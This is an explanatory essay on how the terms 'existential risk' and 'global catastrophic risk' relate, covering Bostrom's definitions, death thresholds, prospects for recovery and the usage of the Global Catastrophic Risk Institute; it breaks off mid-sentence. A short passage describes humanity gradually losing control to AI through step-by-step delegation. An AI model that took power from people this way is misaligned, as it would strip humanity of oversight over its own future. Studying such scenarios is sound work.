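# Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk: How the Two Terms Relate

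## What do the two terms mean, and how large must a disaster be to count?

Global catastrophic risk and existential risk are the two common names for the gravest dangers facing humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, large asteroid impacts and accidents with powerful new technologies. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, but the scheme that most later work starts from distinguishes them. A risk is globally catastrophic if it could seriously harm people across the world. It is existential if it could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off than it might have been. Every existential risk is therefore also a global catastrophic risk, but humanity may be able to recover from a global catastrophe.

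Both terms owe much of their present meaning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He set out the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper. "Global catastrophic risk" came into wider use with a 2008 collection of essays that he edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book's opening chapter gives rough figures for how large such a disaster must be, but other researchers have since proposed much higher ones. As a result, COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe by one standard and falls far short of another.

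### The definitions of 2002 and 2008

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second condition, a disaster could leave billions of people alive and still qualify, provided the loss of potential was drastic and permanent.

Bostrom also uses the word "risk" in a particular sense, to include any outcome that people cannot rule out on the evidence they have. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody at the time could honestly put the probability at zero.

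Global catastrophic risk is the broader and more loosely defined term. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, concede that it "lacks a sharp definition" and use it for any risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Their candidates include volcanic eruptions, pandemics, nuclear accidents, worldwide tyrannies, scientific experiments that get out of control, climate change and economic collapse. Under this definition, the damage does not have to be permanent. It does not have to involve deaths either, since a tyranny or an economic collapse can do serious harm without killing people.

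The editors expected the complaint that such a mixed list makes no sense as a subject, and they answered it partly by pointing to causal links. Many kinds of disaster do much of their harm afterwards, through the breakdown of social order, so research on social collapse applies to both nuclear terrorism and pandemics. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and change the climate. Methods carry over as well, and what psychologists learn about how people misjudge one danger helps in assessing others. Baum, who reviewed the book for the journal *Risk Analysis* and later co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, noted that several of the risks come from technologies that also have large benefits, and that regulators face similar difficulties with each of them.

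The editors argue on practical grounds that attention is scarce and prevention is expensive, so somebody has to compare the dangers before dividing up the money. People who study risks one at a time may fixate on whichever one has caught the public imagination, or support a precaution that reduces one risk but raises the total. The need for comparison is probably the best reason for having the category. It also helps explain why the editors could leave the category's boundaries vague, since a list for comparing priorities does not need an exact entry requirement.

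### The grid

To sort risks, Bostrom and Ćirković describe severity with three variables. Scope is how many people (and other beings that matter morally) a disaster would affect. Intensity is how badly it would affect them. Probability is how likely the disaster is, on the best judgement available. Their diagram plots only scope against intensity, with four levels of scope and three of intensity, which makes twelve cells.

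The bottom row covers personal risks. Its examples are the loss of one hair ("imperceptible"), a stolen car ("endurable"), and a fatal car crash ("terminal"). The local row's examples at the same three levels are congestion from one extra vehicle, a recession in one country, and genocide. The global row, for risks that affect a large part of the human population, has warming of a thousandth of a degree, the 1918 Spanish flu pandemic, and ageing, which the editors mark with a question mark. The top row, "trans-generational", covers harm to the people now alive and to every generation that could come to exist.

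Global catastrophic risks fill four of the twelve cells, where global or trans-generational scope meets endurable or terminal intensity:

- **Global and endurable.** The disaster does great harm to a large part of living humanity without destroying quality of life altogether. The 1918 influenza belongs here.
- **Global and terminal.** The disaster kills or permanently ruins a large part of the living population, but later generations escape. Ageing fits awkwardly: it kills nearly everyone who lives long enough and leaves the species intact.
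- **Trans-generational and endurable.** All later generations inherit the damage but can live with it. A lasting loss of biodiversity would be a plausible case.
- **Trans-generational and terminal.** This is the cell for existential risks, which threaten extinction or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life of Earth-originating intelligent life, compared with what would otherwise have been possible.

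The 2002 paper had a simpler version with six cells, combining three levels of scope with two of intensity. Existential risks were those that were both global and terminal. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as "global endurable" risks, because humanity could eventually recover from either. The 2008 term covers both existential and global endurable risks.

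In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) found several faults in the twelve-cell version. The scope axis mixes space with time. Personal, local and global describe how many people a disaster reaches at one moment, while trans-generational describes how long the effects last. A survivable mutation that one person passes on to all their descendants therefore has no cell. "Terminal" is also a strange word for a column that includes harms people survive, and "imperceptible" is only the mildest kind of endurable. Torres proposed separate axes for spatial and temporal scope. These criticisms of the grid seem right, but they barely affect how the two terms relate, because Torres's scheme still places existential risks inside the wider class.

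*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the grid, renaming "intensity" to "severity" and "terminal" to "crushing", which better suits a harm that some people survive. The larger change was a fifth level of scope, "pan-generational", for harm to all or almost all future generations. "Trans-generational" now meant harm to numerous generations. Only crushing, pan-generational risks count as existential. A thousand-year dark age, however severe, would be trans-generational and so would not count.

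### What the 2008 markers say

The grid has no numbers, but Bostrom and Ćirković separately give figures for deaths and economic damage. A disaster that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, such as a major earthquake, would not qualify as a global catastrophe. One that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. They deliberately leave the range between these figures vague and say that a precise cut-off does not seem necessary at this stage.

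The top of that range is a thousand times the bottom. It includes the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed roughly 230,000 people, and would include a war that killed two million. Later writers have tended to state the threshold more precisely. In the review, Baum reports the book's definition as the upper markers, roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion and above. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Global Catastrophes*, instead list the whole range among minimum damage thresholds, but they misstate the economic figures as $1 billion to $1 trillion. The book's figures are ten times higher at each end, $10 billion and $10 trillion.

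Measured as a share of the world total, the upper economic marker is about a hundred times as strict as the upper marker for deaths. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2008, so 10 million deaths would have been 0.15% of the population. World output that year was about $64 trillion, so $10 trillion would have been roughly 16% of it.

The reason is that the editors' figures imply a rate of $1 million per death, which they never state. Dividing $10 trillion by 10 million deaths gives this rate, as does dividing $10 billion by 10,000 deaths. World output per person in 2008 was about $9,400. One million dollars is about 106 times that, which is also the ratio between the two shares. The comparison is a little unfair, since economic damage can include destroyed property as well as lost output, and the world's total wealth is several times its annual output. Measuring against wealth would narrow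 the gap but not close it.

A fixed threshold also becomes a smaller share of the total as the world's population and economy grow. Ten million deaths is 0.12% of today's population of about 8.3 billion, and $10 trillion is at most about 9% of world output, which is above $110 trillion, before adjusting for inflation.

### Past disasters against the markers

Global catastrophes are common by the death marker. Bostrom and Ćirković give a long list of disasters that killed more than 10 million people, and they call the list very partial. It includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza, both world wars, the Nazi genocides, the famines in British India, the smallpox and other diseases that followed Europeans to the Americas, and probably the Mongol conquests. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks*, a chapter of the same book, notes that the largest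 catastrophes in written history each killed tens of millions of people. The marker is therefore near the low end of the death tolls of the worst recorded disasters.

The editors also stretch the word "global" in their list. The An Shi Rebellion of the eighth century, the Taiping Rebellion of the nineteenth and the famine of the Great Leap Forward all took place in China. These may still count as global, because China has long held a large part of the world's population. The Belgian Congo, which the editors add with a "perhaps", is harder to count as global. The list also includes the Nazi genocides, but the grid classes genocide as a local risk, outside the four catastrophic cells. In practice, the editors seem to accept a high enough death toll in place of worldwide reach.

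COVID-19 closely matches the editors' own example, but whether it reaches the marker of 10 million deaths depends on which deaths one counts. Governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier years, so they include people whom the virus killed without a diagnosis and people who died because hospitals could not treat them for something else. They are the better measure of the pandemic's effect, and even the low end of the range is above 10 million. By the 2008 markers, then, COVID-19 was a global catastrophe, and it belongs in the same cell of the grid as the 1918 influenza, global and endurable.

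### Thresholds of 10% and 25%

Several later researchers have defined the threshold as a share of the population rather than a fixed number of deaths. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report from the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) set it at the death of about 10% of humanity. Gizmodo reported that they judged nuclear war and pandemics most likely to kill that many people.

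Others set the threshold at 25% of the world's population, a figure Baum and Barrett attribute to Atkinson (1999). Kemp and colleagues (2022) also use 25% in *Climate Endgame*, a paper on the worst outcomes of climate change. Their definition of global catastrophic risk requires both this loss of population and severe disruption of critical global systems such as food, within years or decades. A plague that killed a quarter of humanity but left harvests and trade working would not meet this definition. Kemp and colleagues use a separate term, "global decimation risk", for a 10% loss with the same kind of disruption.

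Specifying a period is useful because a death toll means little without a time span and a baseline for comparison. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, and with no time limit, deaths from ageing would eventually pass any threshold. The deaths in the Americas after 1492 took place over more than a century, so whether they meet a threshold can depend on the period used.

In a world of 8.3 billion people, a disaster that killed 10% would cause 830 million deaths, and one that killed 25% would cause about 2.1 billion. These tolls are about 14 and 35 times that of the Second World War, which Yudkowsky puts at 60 million. The table converts the tolls of past disasters to the same scale, using rough world populations of 450 million before the Black Death, 1.8 billion in 1918, 2.3 billion in 1940 and 7.9 billion in 2021.

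| Disaster | Deaths | Share of world population | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, Europe only | about 25 million | about 6% | about 460 million |
| First World War | 15–20 million | about 1% | 70–90 million |
| 1918 influenza | 25–100 million | 1.4–5.6% | 115–460 million |
| Second World War | 60 million | 2.6% | about 215 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | 14.9 million | 0.2% | about 16 million |

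All five pass the 2008 death marker, but on these figures none reaches 10%, let alone 25%. The Black Death is the most likely to have reached 10%, and no twentieth-century disaster did. The figure in the table assumes that the Black Death killed a third of some 75 million Europeans. If it killed half of them, as some historians believe, the share rises to about 8%, and deaths in the Middle East, North Africa and Asia could bring it above 10%. The Mongol conquests and the epidemics in the Americas may also have come close, though the population figures for both are reconstructions with wide margins of error.

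The range for the 1918 influenza is wide because sources disagree on the death toll. Yudkowsky gives 25 to 50 million deaths, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from artificial intelligence, gives 50 to 100 million. The survey names the pandemic as a historical example of a catastrophic risk and sets the threshold at about 10% of the global population. Even 100 million deaths would have been less than 6%, so the pandemic qualifies only because the threshold counts people "affected" rather than people killed. By most estimates, around a third of the world caught the disease. COVID-19 would also qualify easily on that reading, and so would a severe enough recession. The choice between counting people affected and counting people killed can therefore matter as much as the choice between a threshold of 10 million deaths and one of 10% of humanity.

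The threshold affects what researchers can learn from history. By the 2008 death marker, at least five global catastrophes have occurred in the past 120 years (the two world wars, the 1918 influenza, the Great Leap famine and COVID-19), enough for a crude estimate of how often they happen. By the 10% threshold, none has occurred in that period, so researchers have to base their estimates on models and judgement. Two forecasts of the chance of a "global catastrophe" this century may therefore differ enormously just because they use different thresholds.

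This literature contains no argument that establishes any one of these numbers as correct, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute regards all such cut-offs as arbitrary. Some AI bills call losses "catastrophic" even when they are far below the lower 2008 markers. The 10% threshold is more useful for comparing dangers that could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people. But it excludes every disaster that people now alive remember, so it is a poor guide to ordinary usage, in which a pandemic that killed 15 million people would be a global catastrophe.

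## When does a global catastrophe count as existential?

A global catastrophe is existential if humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have held, regardless of how many people die. A war that killed seven billion people would not qualify if the survivors' descendants rebuilt within a few centuries, but a bloodless change of government would if it trapped every later generation in misery. The loss also has to be drastic. When the last speaker of a language dies, something is lost for good, but humanity's prospects stay much the same.

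### Three paths after a catastrophe

*Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes three paths that civilization could take after a global catastrophe, plotting total human welfare against time in a diagram adapted from Maher and Baum's *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* (2013). If humanity goes extinct, welfare drops to zero and stays there. If people survive but civilization does not recover, they live on in a diminished state until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, in roughly a billion years. If civilization recovers, it returns to roughly its present level and may exceed it. Extinction and survival without recovery are both existential catastrophes, and Baum and Barrett judge the long-term losses from the two to be comparable.

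A nuclear winter could lead to any of these futures. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, including in countries that took no part in the war. To cause extinction, the cold would have to outlast food supplies everywhere, or leave survivors too few and scattered to sustain a population. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, report estimates of the smallest viable human population ranging from 150 to 40,000 people. They find it plausible that extinction is hard to reach without one decisive blow, since some people could live on stored food or on food made from biomass or fossil fuels. Survivors might recover fully or remain farmers who never regained industry, and the death toll could be the same in both cases.

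Even if civilization recovered, a catastrophe could cause a long-term loss by delaying something larger, such as the settlement of space. The loss would be permanent if civilization would otherwise have kept doubling in size at regular intervals forever. A setback of ten doublings would then leave it, at every later date, at about a thousandth of the size it would have had, even after a complete recovery. But Baum and colleagues expect growth to reach a ceiling, at least in the regions that a spacefaring civilization settles first, because any region can support only so much. The delayed civilization would eventually catch up in those regions.

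### One hazard, two risks

Nuclear war therefore carries both kinds of risk. Its existential risk is the sum of two parts:

*existential risk = chance of direct extinction + (chance of a survivable global catastrophe × chance that the survivors never recover)*

"Never recover" covers both survivors who live on in a reduced state and survivors who die out later. To see how the parts combine, take some invented figures for nuclear war over the next century. Say that the chance of direct extinction is 0.1% and the chance of a survivable global catastrophe is 5%. The global catastrophic risk is then 5.1%, whatever happens afterwards. The existential risk depends heavily on the chance of recovery:

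| Chance that survivors never recover (invented) | Global catastrophic risk | Existential risk | Share of existential risk from failed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.1% | 0.15% | 33% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 96% |

Two analysts could agree on the probability of a nuclear catastrophe and still differ by a factor of 17 on the existential risk. In the middle row, halving the chance of direct extinction would lower the existential risk from 0.6% to 0.55%. Halving the chance of failed recovery, perhaps with food stocks and preserved seeds, would lower it to 0.35%.

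A survivable catastrophe can also do long-term harm by making another disaster more likely, which makes it an existential risk factor. The EA Forum reference page *Global catastrophic risk* gives the example of climate change that raises political tensions and so hastens a nuclear or biological war. Suppose the nuclear war in the table raised the existential risk from everything else from 2% to 4%, even if the world rebuilt. With a 10% chance of failed recovery, this would add 5% × 90% × 2%, or 0.09%, to the total existential risk, almost as much as the chance of direct extinction.

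Risk factors need not be catastrophes. Hostility between great powers could raise several existential risks even without war. The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses risk factors in *The Precipice* (2020), measures a factor by how much total existential risk would fall without it, much as health researchers estimate how much disease would disappear if nobody smoked. These figures do not add up to the total because they can overlap. For example, a war that leads to the release of an engineered virus would count under both war and pandemics.

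### Would the survivors recover?

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for treating extinction as a special case. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite. He reasoned that civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so extinction would prevent nearly all of the history civilization could have.

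Baum and Barrett object that this assumes the surviving 1% would quickly rebuild, with no long-term loss. If they never rebuilt, the war that killed 99% could be nearly as bad as extinction. Baum and Barrett similarly criticize Bostrom for playing down the 1918 influenza and the two world wars in 2013 because they hardly show on a graph of world population. They reply that such disasters should be compared with how history would have gone otherwise, and that a small loss becomes enormous if it lasts long enough. This is sound in principle, but they offer no evidence that any of these disasters did leave a lasting loss. According to EA Forum, even the Black Death, the usual historical example, had no obvious effect on humanity's long-term potential.

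One per cent of today's population is 83 million people, about 2,000 times the highest estimate of a viable population. With that many survivors, humanity would probably last, at least if many of them lived near one another. It is harder to judge whether they would regain an advanced civilization. According to Baum (2022) in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ord both argue briefly that full recovery is very likely in most cases, while Baum and colleagues are less hopeful in their longer analysis.

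Ord points out that isolated peoples founded civilizations independently several times. Survivors would also have advantages those founders lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, tools, books and smelted metal. Ord expects coal to be easier to reach through abandoned mines than it was in the eighteenth century. Bostrom was more guarded in his 2002 paper, warning that survivors might be unable to recover once earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, although preserved knowledge could make recovery easier.

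Baum and colleagues largely share this optimism about farming. They think agriculture has a substantial chance of surviving the catastrophe, and that there is only a small chance people would lose it and never regain it. Survivors would remember that farming works and could look for seeds and manuals. But damaged soils, depleted phosphorus for fertilizer and an unfamiliar climate could make farming harder. Farming arose in the unusually stable warm period of the last 10,000 years, and if survivors did not restart it soon, their descendants might have to wait for similar conditions to return.

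They are much less confident about industry. If a catastrophe destroyed it, they consider permanent loss about as likely as recovery. The industrial revolution happened only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, India, Greece and Rome all had advanced farming societies and large trading networks but never industrialized on their own. Historians credit Britain's success to some combination of expensive labour, cheap energy, available capital, Enlightenment science and favourable institutions, and these conditions might not occur together again. The cheapest fuels and ores would be gone. Survivors might even blame industry for the disaster and reject it.

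Baum and colleagues also give reasons to hope that survivors might rebuild industry. They would still have water and wind power, they could find large amounts of refined metal in cities and landfills, and they would know from the ruins that industry is possible. A footnote adds that the fact that industry began only in Britain may mean little, because it spread so fast that other societies had little time to develop it independently.

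The independent civilizations that Ord cites are good evidence that people would return to farming and cities, but not that industry would follow. The pessimistic case is not strong either. Baum and colleagues drew their probability curves by hand to stress that the curves are tentative, so their even odds that industry would return are closer to an admission of ignorance than to an estimate. A delay of 50,000 years is tiny compared with a billion years, which supports the optimistic case, although a small population would face other dangers during the delay.

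Whether a catastrophe counts as existential also depends on what people mean by recovery. According to *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a continuing literature review on societal collapse, the time needed varies with how complex the society was, how much it lost and what level it has to regain. A return to farming villages would be a kind of recovery, but if society never developed any further, the catastrophe would still be existential in Bostrom's sense.

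### How bad is a catastrophe compared with extinction?

Baum turns the dispute into a single ratio, w(c). It is the expected long-term loss from a catastrophe c, divided by the expected long-term loss from human extinction:

*w(c) = expected loss from c ÷ expected loss from extinction*

A catastrophe as bad as extinction has a w of 1, and one with no lasting importance has a w near 0. Suppose a nuclear winter has a 10% chance of ending in failed recovery. If failed recovery forfeits nearly everything and successful recovery almost nothing, the nuclear winter has a w of about 0.1.

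Parfit's ranking holds even if there is considerable doubt about whether the survivors would recover. If w is 0.1 for the war that kills 99%, the loss from peace to that war is 0.1 and the further loss from that war to extinction is 0.9, nine times as much. The order reverses only if w is above 0.5. To overturn the ranking, Baum and Barrett would need to show that the survivors would probably fail to recover, or that even a recovered world would lose a great deal. Their objection does show that the difference between killing 99% and killing 100% may be much smaller than Parfit believed.

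The ratio also depends on how far ahead one looks. Baum notes that for someone concerned only with the near future, a catastrophe that killed half of humanity might have a w of about 0.5, no matter how well the survivors' descendants fared.

Baum introduced the ratio to question a reassuring argument about natural hazards. Humans have survived about 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and disease, which suggests a natural extinction risk of around two in a million per year. But civilization is only about 10,000 years old, and electricity grids are far younger. A strong solar storm would have done almost no harm for most of human history, but today it could disrupt power networks and satellites. The long record of survival is still reassuring if collapse has a w near 0, but it is mostly irrelevant if w is large.

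Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a definition that makes nearly the same comparison. Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it reduces the expected value of humanity's future by a large fraction of the amount that immediate, painless extinction would. In Baum's terms, w must exceed a cut-off, for which Greaves suggests 0.9 and says 0.5 would also be reasonable.

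This definition is *ex ante*, meaning that it classifies an event by the prospects it leaves, whereas an *ex post* definition classifies it by what actually follows. The two differ on one of Greaves's examples, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. On the *ex ante* view, the takeover is an existential catastrophe from the start, even if rebels later succeed. On the *ex post* view, their success would mean that it had never been one, so nobody living under the regime could know whether it was.

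On the *ex post* view, helping a stranger across the road would also count as an existential catastrophe if it happened to set off a chain of accidents that ended in permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, and leans towards the *ex ante* approach.

In the *ex post* sense, which the formula for existential risk above uses, a nuclear winter with a w of 0.1 has a 10% chance of turning out to be an existential catastrophe. In the *ex ante* sense, the winter is not an existential catastrophe when it happens, because 0.1 is far below either cut-off. It is an existential risk factor, and the existential catastrophe happens later if the survivors' prospects fade.

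Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe by the loss of "potential". If potential meant the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship that rebels might still overthrow would have destroyed none of it. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, which makes definitions based on potential equivalent to those based on expected value.

There is no settled cut-off for how much of humanity's potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential. Ord writes that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, proposes stating explicitly that an existential catastrophe destroys "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. Aird calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and says they can still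 be important. Suppose that extreme climate change permanently reduced the number of people the Earth could support by 60%, and that humanity never left the planet. If value is proportional to population, this would be existential under Greaves's lower cut-off of 0.5 but probably not under Aird's standard.

### Permanent outcomes that kill few people

If every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, every existential catastrophe must meet the 2008 description, "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers clearly do. Permanent outcomes in which few people die are harder to classify.

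A stable world tyranny counts as a global catastrophe, since worldwide tyranny is on Bostrom and Ćirković's list. In Greaves's existential version, advanced technology lets an oppressive regime keep permanent control, and most future people live in very poor conditions.

Gradual loss of human control to AI is harder to classify because it could end in more than one way. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes an "accumulative" path in which smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse would count as a global catastrophe. Kasirzadeh contrasts this path with Ord's view of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". But Ord also allows for slow disasters, and dates the catastrophe to when it becomes unavoidable. Aird goes further and argues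 that humanity could lose its potential without anyone noticing.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how people and institutions could hand over decisions to AI step by step until humanity had permanently lost any meaningful influence over its future, "potentially despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". Such delegation would count as existential only if people had no realistic way to take the decisions back.

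The 2008 wording does not clearly cover a future in which humanity is prosperous but powerless. The loss of power is serious global damage if well-being includes control over one's own life and society, but it may be no damage at all if well-being means health, comfort and happiness. It is also unclear whether this outcome is existential, because powerless people might still have a very good future. Someone who measures potential by welfare alone could deny that there had been any drastic loss.

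The word "damage" fits permanent stagnation least well, because nobody in a stagnant world need be worse off than people are today. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, locking in that state would still be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, which he compares to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once but loses most of what adult life could have offered.

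The wording can still cover stagnation if "damage" means a shortfall from what would otherwise have been possible, which is how Bostrom and Ćirković describe the loss in their existential cell. But many missed opportunities would then count as damage too. A century's delay in curing a common disease could qualify as a global catastrophe, though few people would call it one.

The claim that existential catastrophes are a subset of global catastrophes is easier to defend under the 2008 definition than under definitions that require a minimum death toll. A tyranny, a loss of control or a stagnation that killed almost nobody would meet neither the 10% nor the 25% threshold. Under those definitions, it could be an existential catastrophe without being a global one, so the two categories would overlap without one containing the other.

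## How do the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and other researchers use the two terms?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) often uses "global catastrophic risk" for something close to what Bostrom calls existential risk. Its founders care most about catastrophes that would do lasting damage, and they consider the choice of term minor. Some other researchers treat existential risks as one kind of global catastrophic risk, some put the two in separate classes, and some use the terms as synonyms. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term alone which outcomes an estimate covers.

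### How GCRI's definition changed

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded GCRI in 2011. GCRI describes its subject as events that could "significantly harm or even destroy human civilization at the global scale". This wording leaves open whether the harm must last. Baum (2010) uses nearly the same words on a personal web page, where he also describes existential risk as the risk that humanity would no longer exist and notes that Bostrom's definition differs slightly.

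In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell, Seth Baum identified two common meanings of "existential risk" (GiveWell's notes, *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013*, 2013). One was human extinction, and the other, Bostrom's, was an event that could greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants accomplish. Baum said many people used "global catastrophic risk" in much the same way as Bostrom's term. But some definitions also included events such as the Second World War, which did a lot of damage without much affecting humanity's long-term development.

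A year later, Baum and Handoh (2014), in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms*, sought to connect global catastrophes with planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on how far people can safely disturb natural systems. They defined global catastrophic risk as "the risk of crossing a large and damaging human system threshold", a definition that depends on neither deaths nor the distant future. Baum explains in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* that such a catastrophe exceeds civilization's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and stay in the same general state.

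Under this definition, a plague that killed 5% of humanity could be a global catastrophe if it brought down trade and government, while one that killed 15% might not be if they survived. Nobody knows where the threshold lies. Historical collapses, such as that of the Akkadian Empire about 4,200 years ago, were regional, and modern civilization may be more resilient than those societies in some ways and less in others. Trade lets unharmed regions help damaged ones, but supply chains with little slack can spread a failure around the world.

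By 2015, GCRI's usage was causing some confusion. Baum (2015) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that GCRI focused on catastrophes that could cause "major permanent harm", and that this was similar to some uses of "existential risk".

In a 2022 paper, Baum redefined a global catastrophe as something that causes a "significant reduction" in the value civilization could be expected to produce over the very long run, including any future in space. Even a long delay in expanding into space could qualify. Baum adds in a footnote that any distinction between global catastrophic risk and existential risk is unimportant for the paper's purposes.

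This definition is much closer to Bostrom's existential risk than to the 2008 definition of global catastrophic risk, which doesn't require permanence. It is still broader than Bostrom's, because "significant" is a weaker requirement than "drastic" and because a civilization that was only delayed might lose none of its final prospects. The definition gives no figure for "significant". If value accrued evenly, a thousand-year delay in a billion-year future would lose only about a millionth of the total, though that is still a thousand years of an entire civilization.

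### The 2018 case against both words

In their 2018 paper, Baum and Barrett list ten terms that writers had used for this family of ideas since the 1950s, including "doomsday", "oblivion", "global megacrisis" and "ultimate harm". They criticize both of the terms that became standard.

"Existential" suggests that something stops existing, either the species or its civilization. But Bostrom's definition also covers a humanity that survives with permanently reduced potential. Baum and Barrett do not think this is "existential" in any meaningful sense, and add that the future should be judged by how it actually goes rather than how well it could have gone. Some researchers avoid the problem by reserving "existential risk" for extinction. Baum and Barrett consider this better English, but it leaves out permanent collapse, which could be almost as bad.

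"Global" describes geographic extent, so it does not distinguish a disaster that lasts a decade from one that lasts forever. It also does not imply a minimum amount of harm. Baum and Barrett imagine a terrorist attack at a tourist site that kills one visitor from each continent. The attack is a catastrophe for families all over the world, but nobody would call it a global catastrophe in the technical sense. Researchers have added numerical thresholds to set a minimum, but Baum and Barrett object that these are arbitrary and do not reflect any deeper reason for concern.

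The criticism of "existential" is stronger than the criticism of thresholds, because experienced researchers do drift towards the narrower meaning. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) accepts that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, but uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk for the review. Any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but there can still be a reason for putting it in one range rather than another. Kemp and colleagues chose 25% of the population to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have already lived through.

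Baum and Barrett suggest that the most precise term might be "permanent catastrophe", for any event that lowers humanity's total welfare at every later moment. This term emphasizes duration and sets no minimum size, so, as they point out, it could include a single death if the effects of that death never faded. It would also exclude a nuclear winter that killed four billion people if civilization later returned to the path it would have taken. For these reasons, the term would not help much in setting priorities.

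They do not insist on the proposal. They think any of the ten terms should be fine and that researchers are wise to avoid arguments over terminology, which can take up much of a field's time. They consider it more important that the analysis of the risks is correct. This is sensible advice for people who state their definitions, but the confusion Baum described in 2015 suggests that readers often supply their own definitions.

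### The Second World War under the 2008 and 2022 definitions

The Second World War was plainly a global catastrophe in Bostrom and Ćirković's sense, and what happened afterwards makes no difference.

Under Baum's 2022 definition, the answer depends almost entirely on what happened after the war. World population and output soon passed their pre-war levels, which suggests no lasting loss. But the war also produced the atomic bomb. If that reduced humanity's chance of a long future by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about 1% of everything at stake, an enormous amount in absolute terms. Applying the definition would then require deciding whether 1% was "significant", and whether another government would have built the bomb within a few years anyway. The war also led to the United Nations, which may have reduced the danger.

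GCRI's founders have treated the war differently at different times. In 2013, Baum used it as an example of great damage without a significant long-term effect. In 2018, Baum and Barrett criticized Bostrom for dismissing it on similar grounds. By Bostrom's definition, the war was not an existential catastrophe even if it did reduce humanity's prospects by 1%, because nearly all of them remained.

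The 2022 definition thus focuses on what matters most for the distant future, but it is hard to apply. Historians can estimate how many people a war killed but not its effect on the next billion years, and they would also have to agree on what makes a future valuable. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, raised the related concern, in an exchange with Baum, that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative, so a value judgement may pass for a plain description.

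### Should researchers merge the terms?

There is a reasonable case for treating existential and global catastrophic risk as one subject. Nobody can know beforehand whether the survivors of a nuclear war would recover, so a researcher who studies only existential risks must also study wars that leave survivors. Many precautions also apply to both kinds of risk. In the GiveWell interview, Baum listed larger grain stores, bunkers, local self-sufficiency and goodwill between nations as protection against a wide range of catastrophes. Separating the two sharply could also lead people to neglect disasters that fall just short of extinction.

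Kemp (2023) argues that existing definitions of "existential" are not useful for assessing catastrophic risk and that it makes little sense to ask whether climate change is an existential threat.

*Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum 2024) also treats the terms as interchangeable for its own purposes, but one of its examples shows a problem with this. In a world 20°C warmer, some regions would be too hot for the human body to tolerate for part of the year, although people could still live on certain coasts and at high altitude. Ord calls this an unparalleled tragedy but doubts that heat stress alone could cause an existential catastrophe. Baum replies that Ord's definition is unreasonably extreme, because an event would not count as an existential catastrophe if it left humanity even a tiny chance of fulfilling its potential.

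That reading seems too strict. Ord allows for some potential to remain after an existential catastrophe, and an existential *risk* requires only a chance of such a catastrophe. But even on a fairer reading, the two terms still differ. Warming of 20°C would surely seriously damage human well-being worldwide, but its effect on humanity's long-term potential is debatable.

The strongest reason to keep the ideas apart is that merging them can reverse priorities. Baum and Barrett, adapting earlier work by Barrett, measure the value of a precaution like this:

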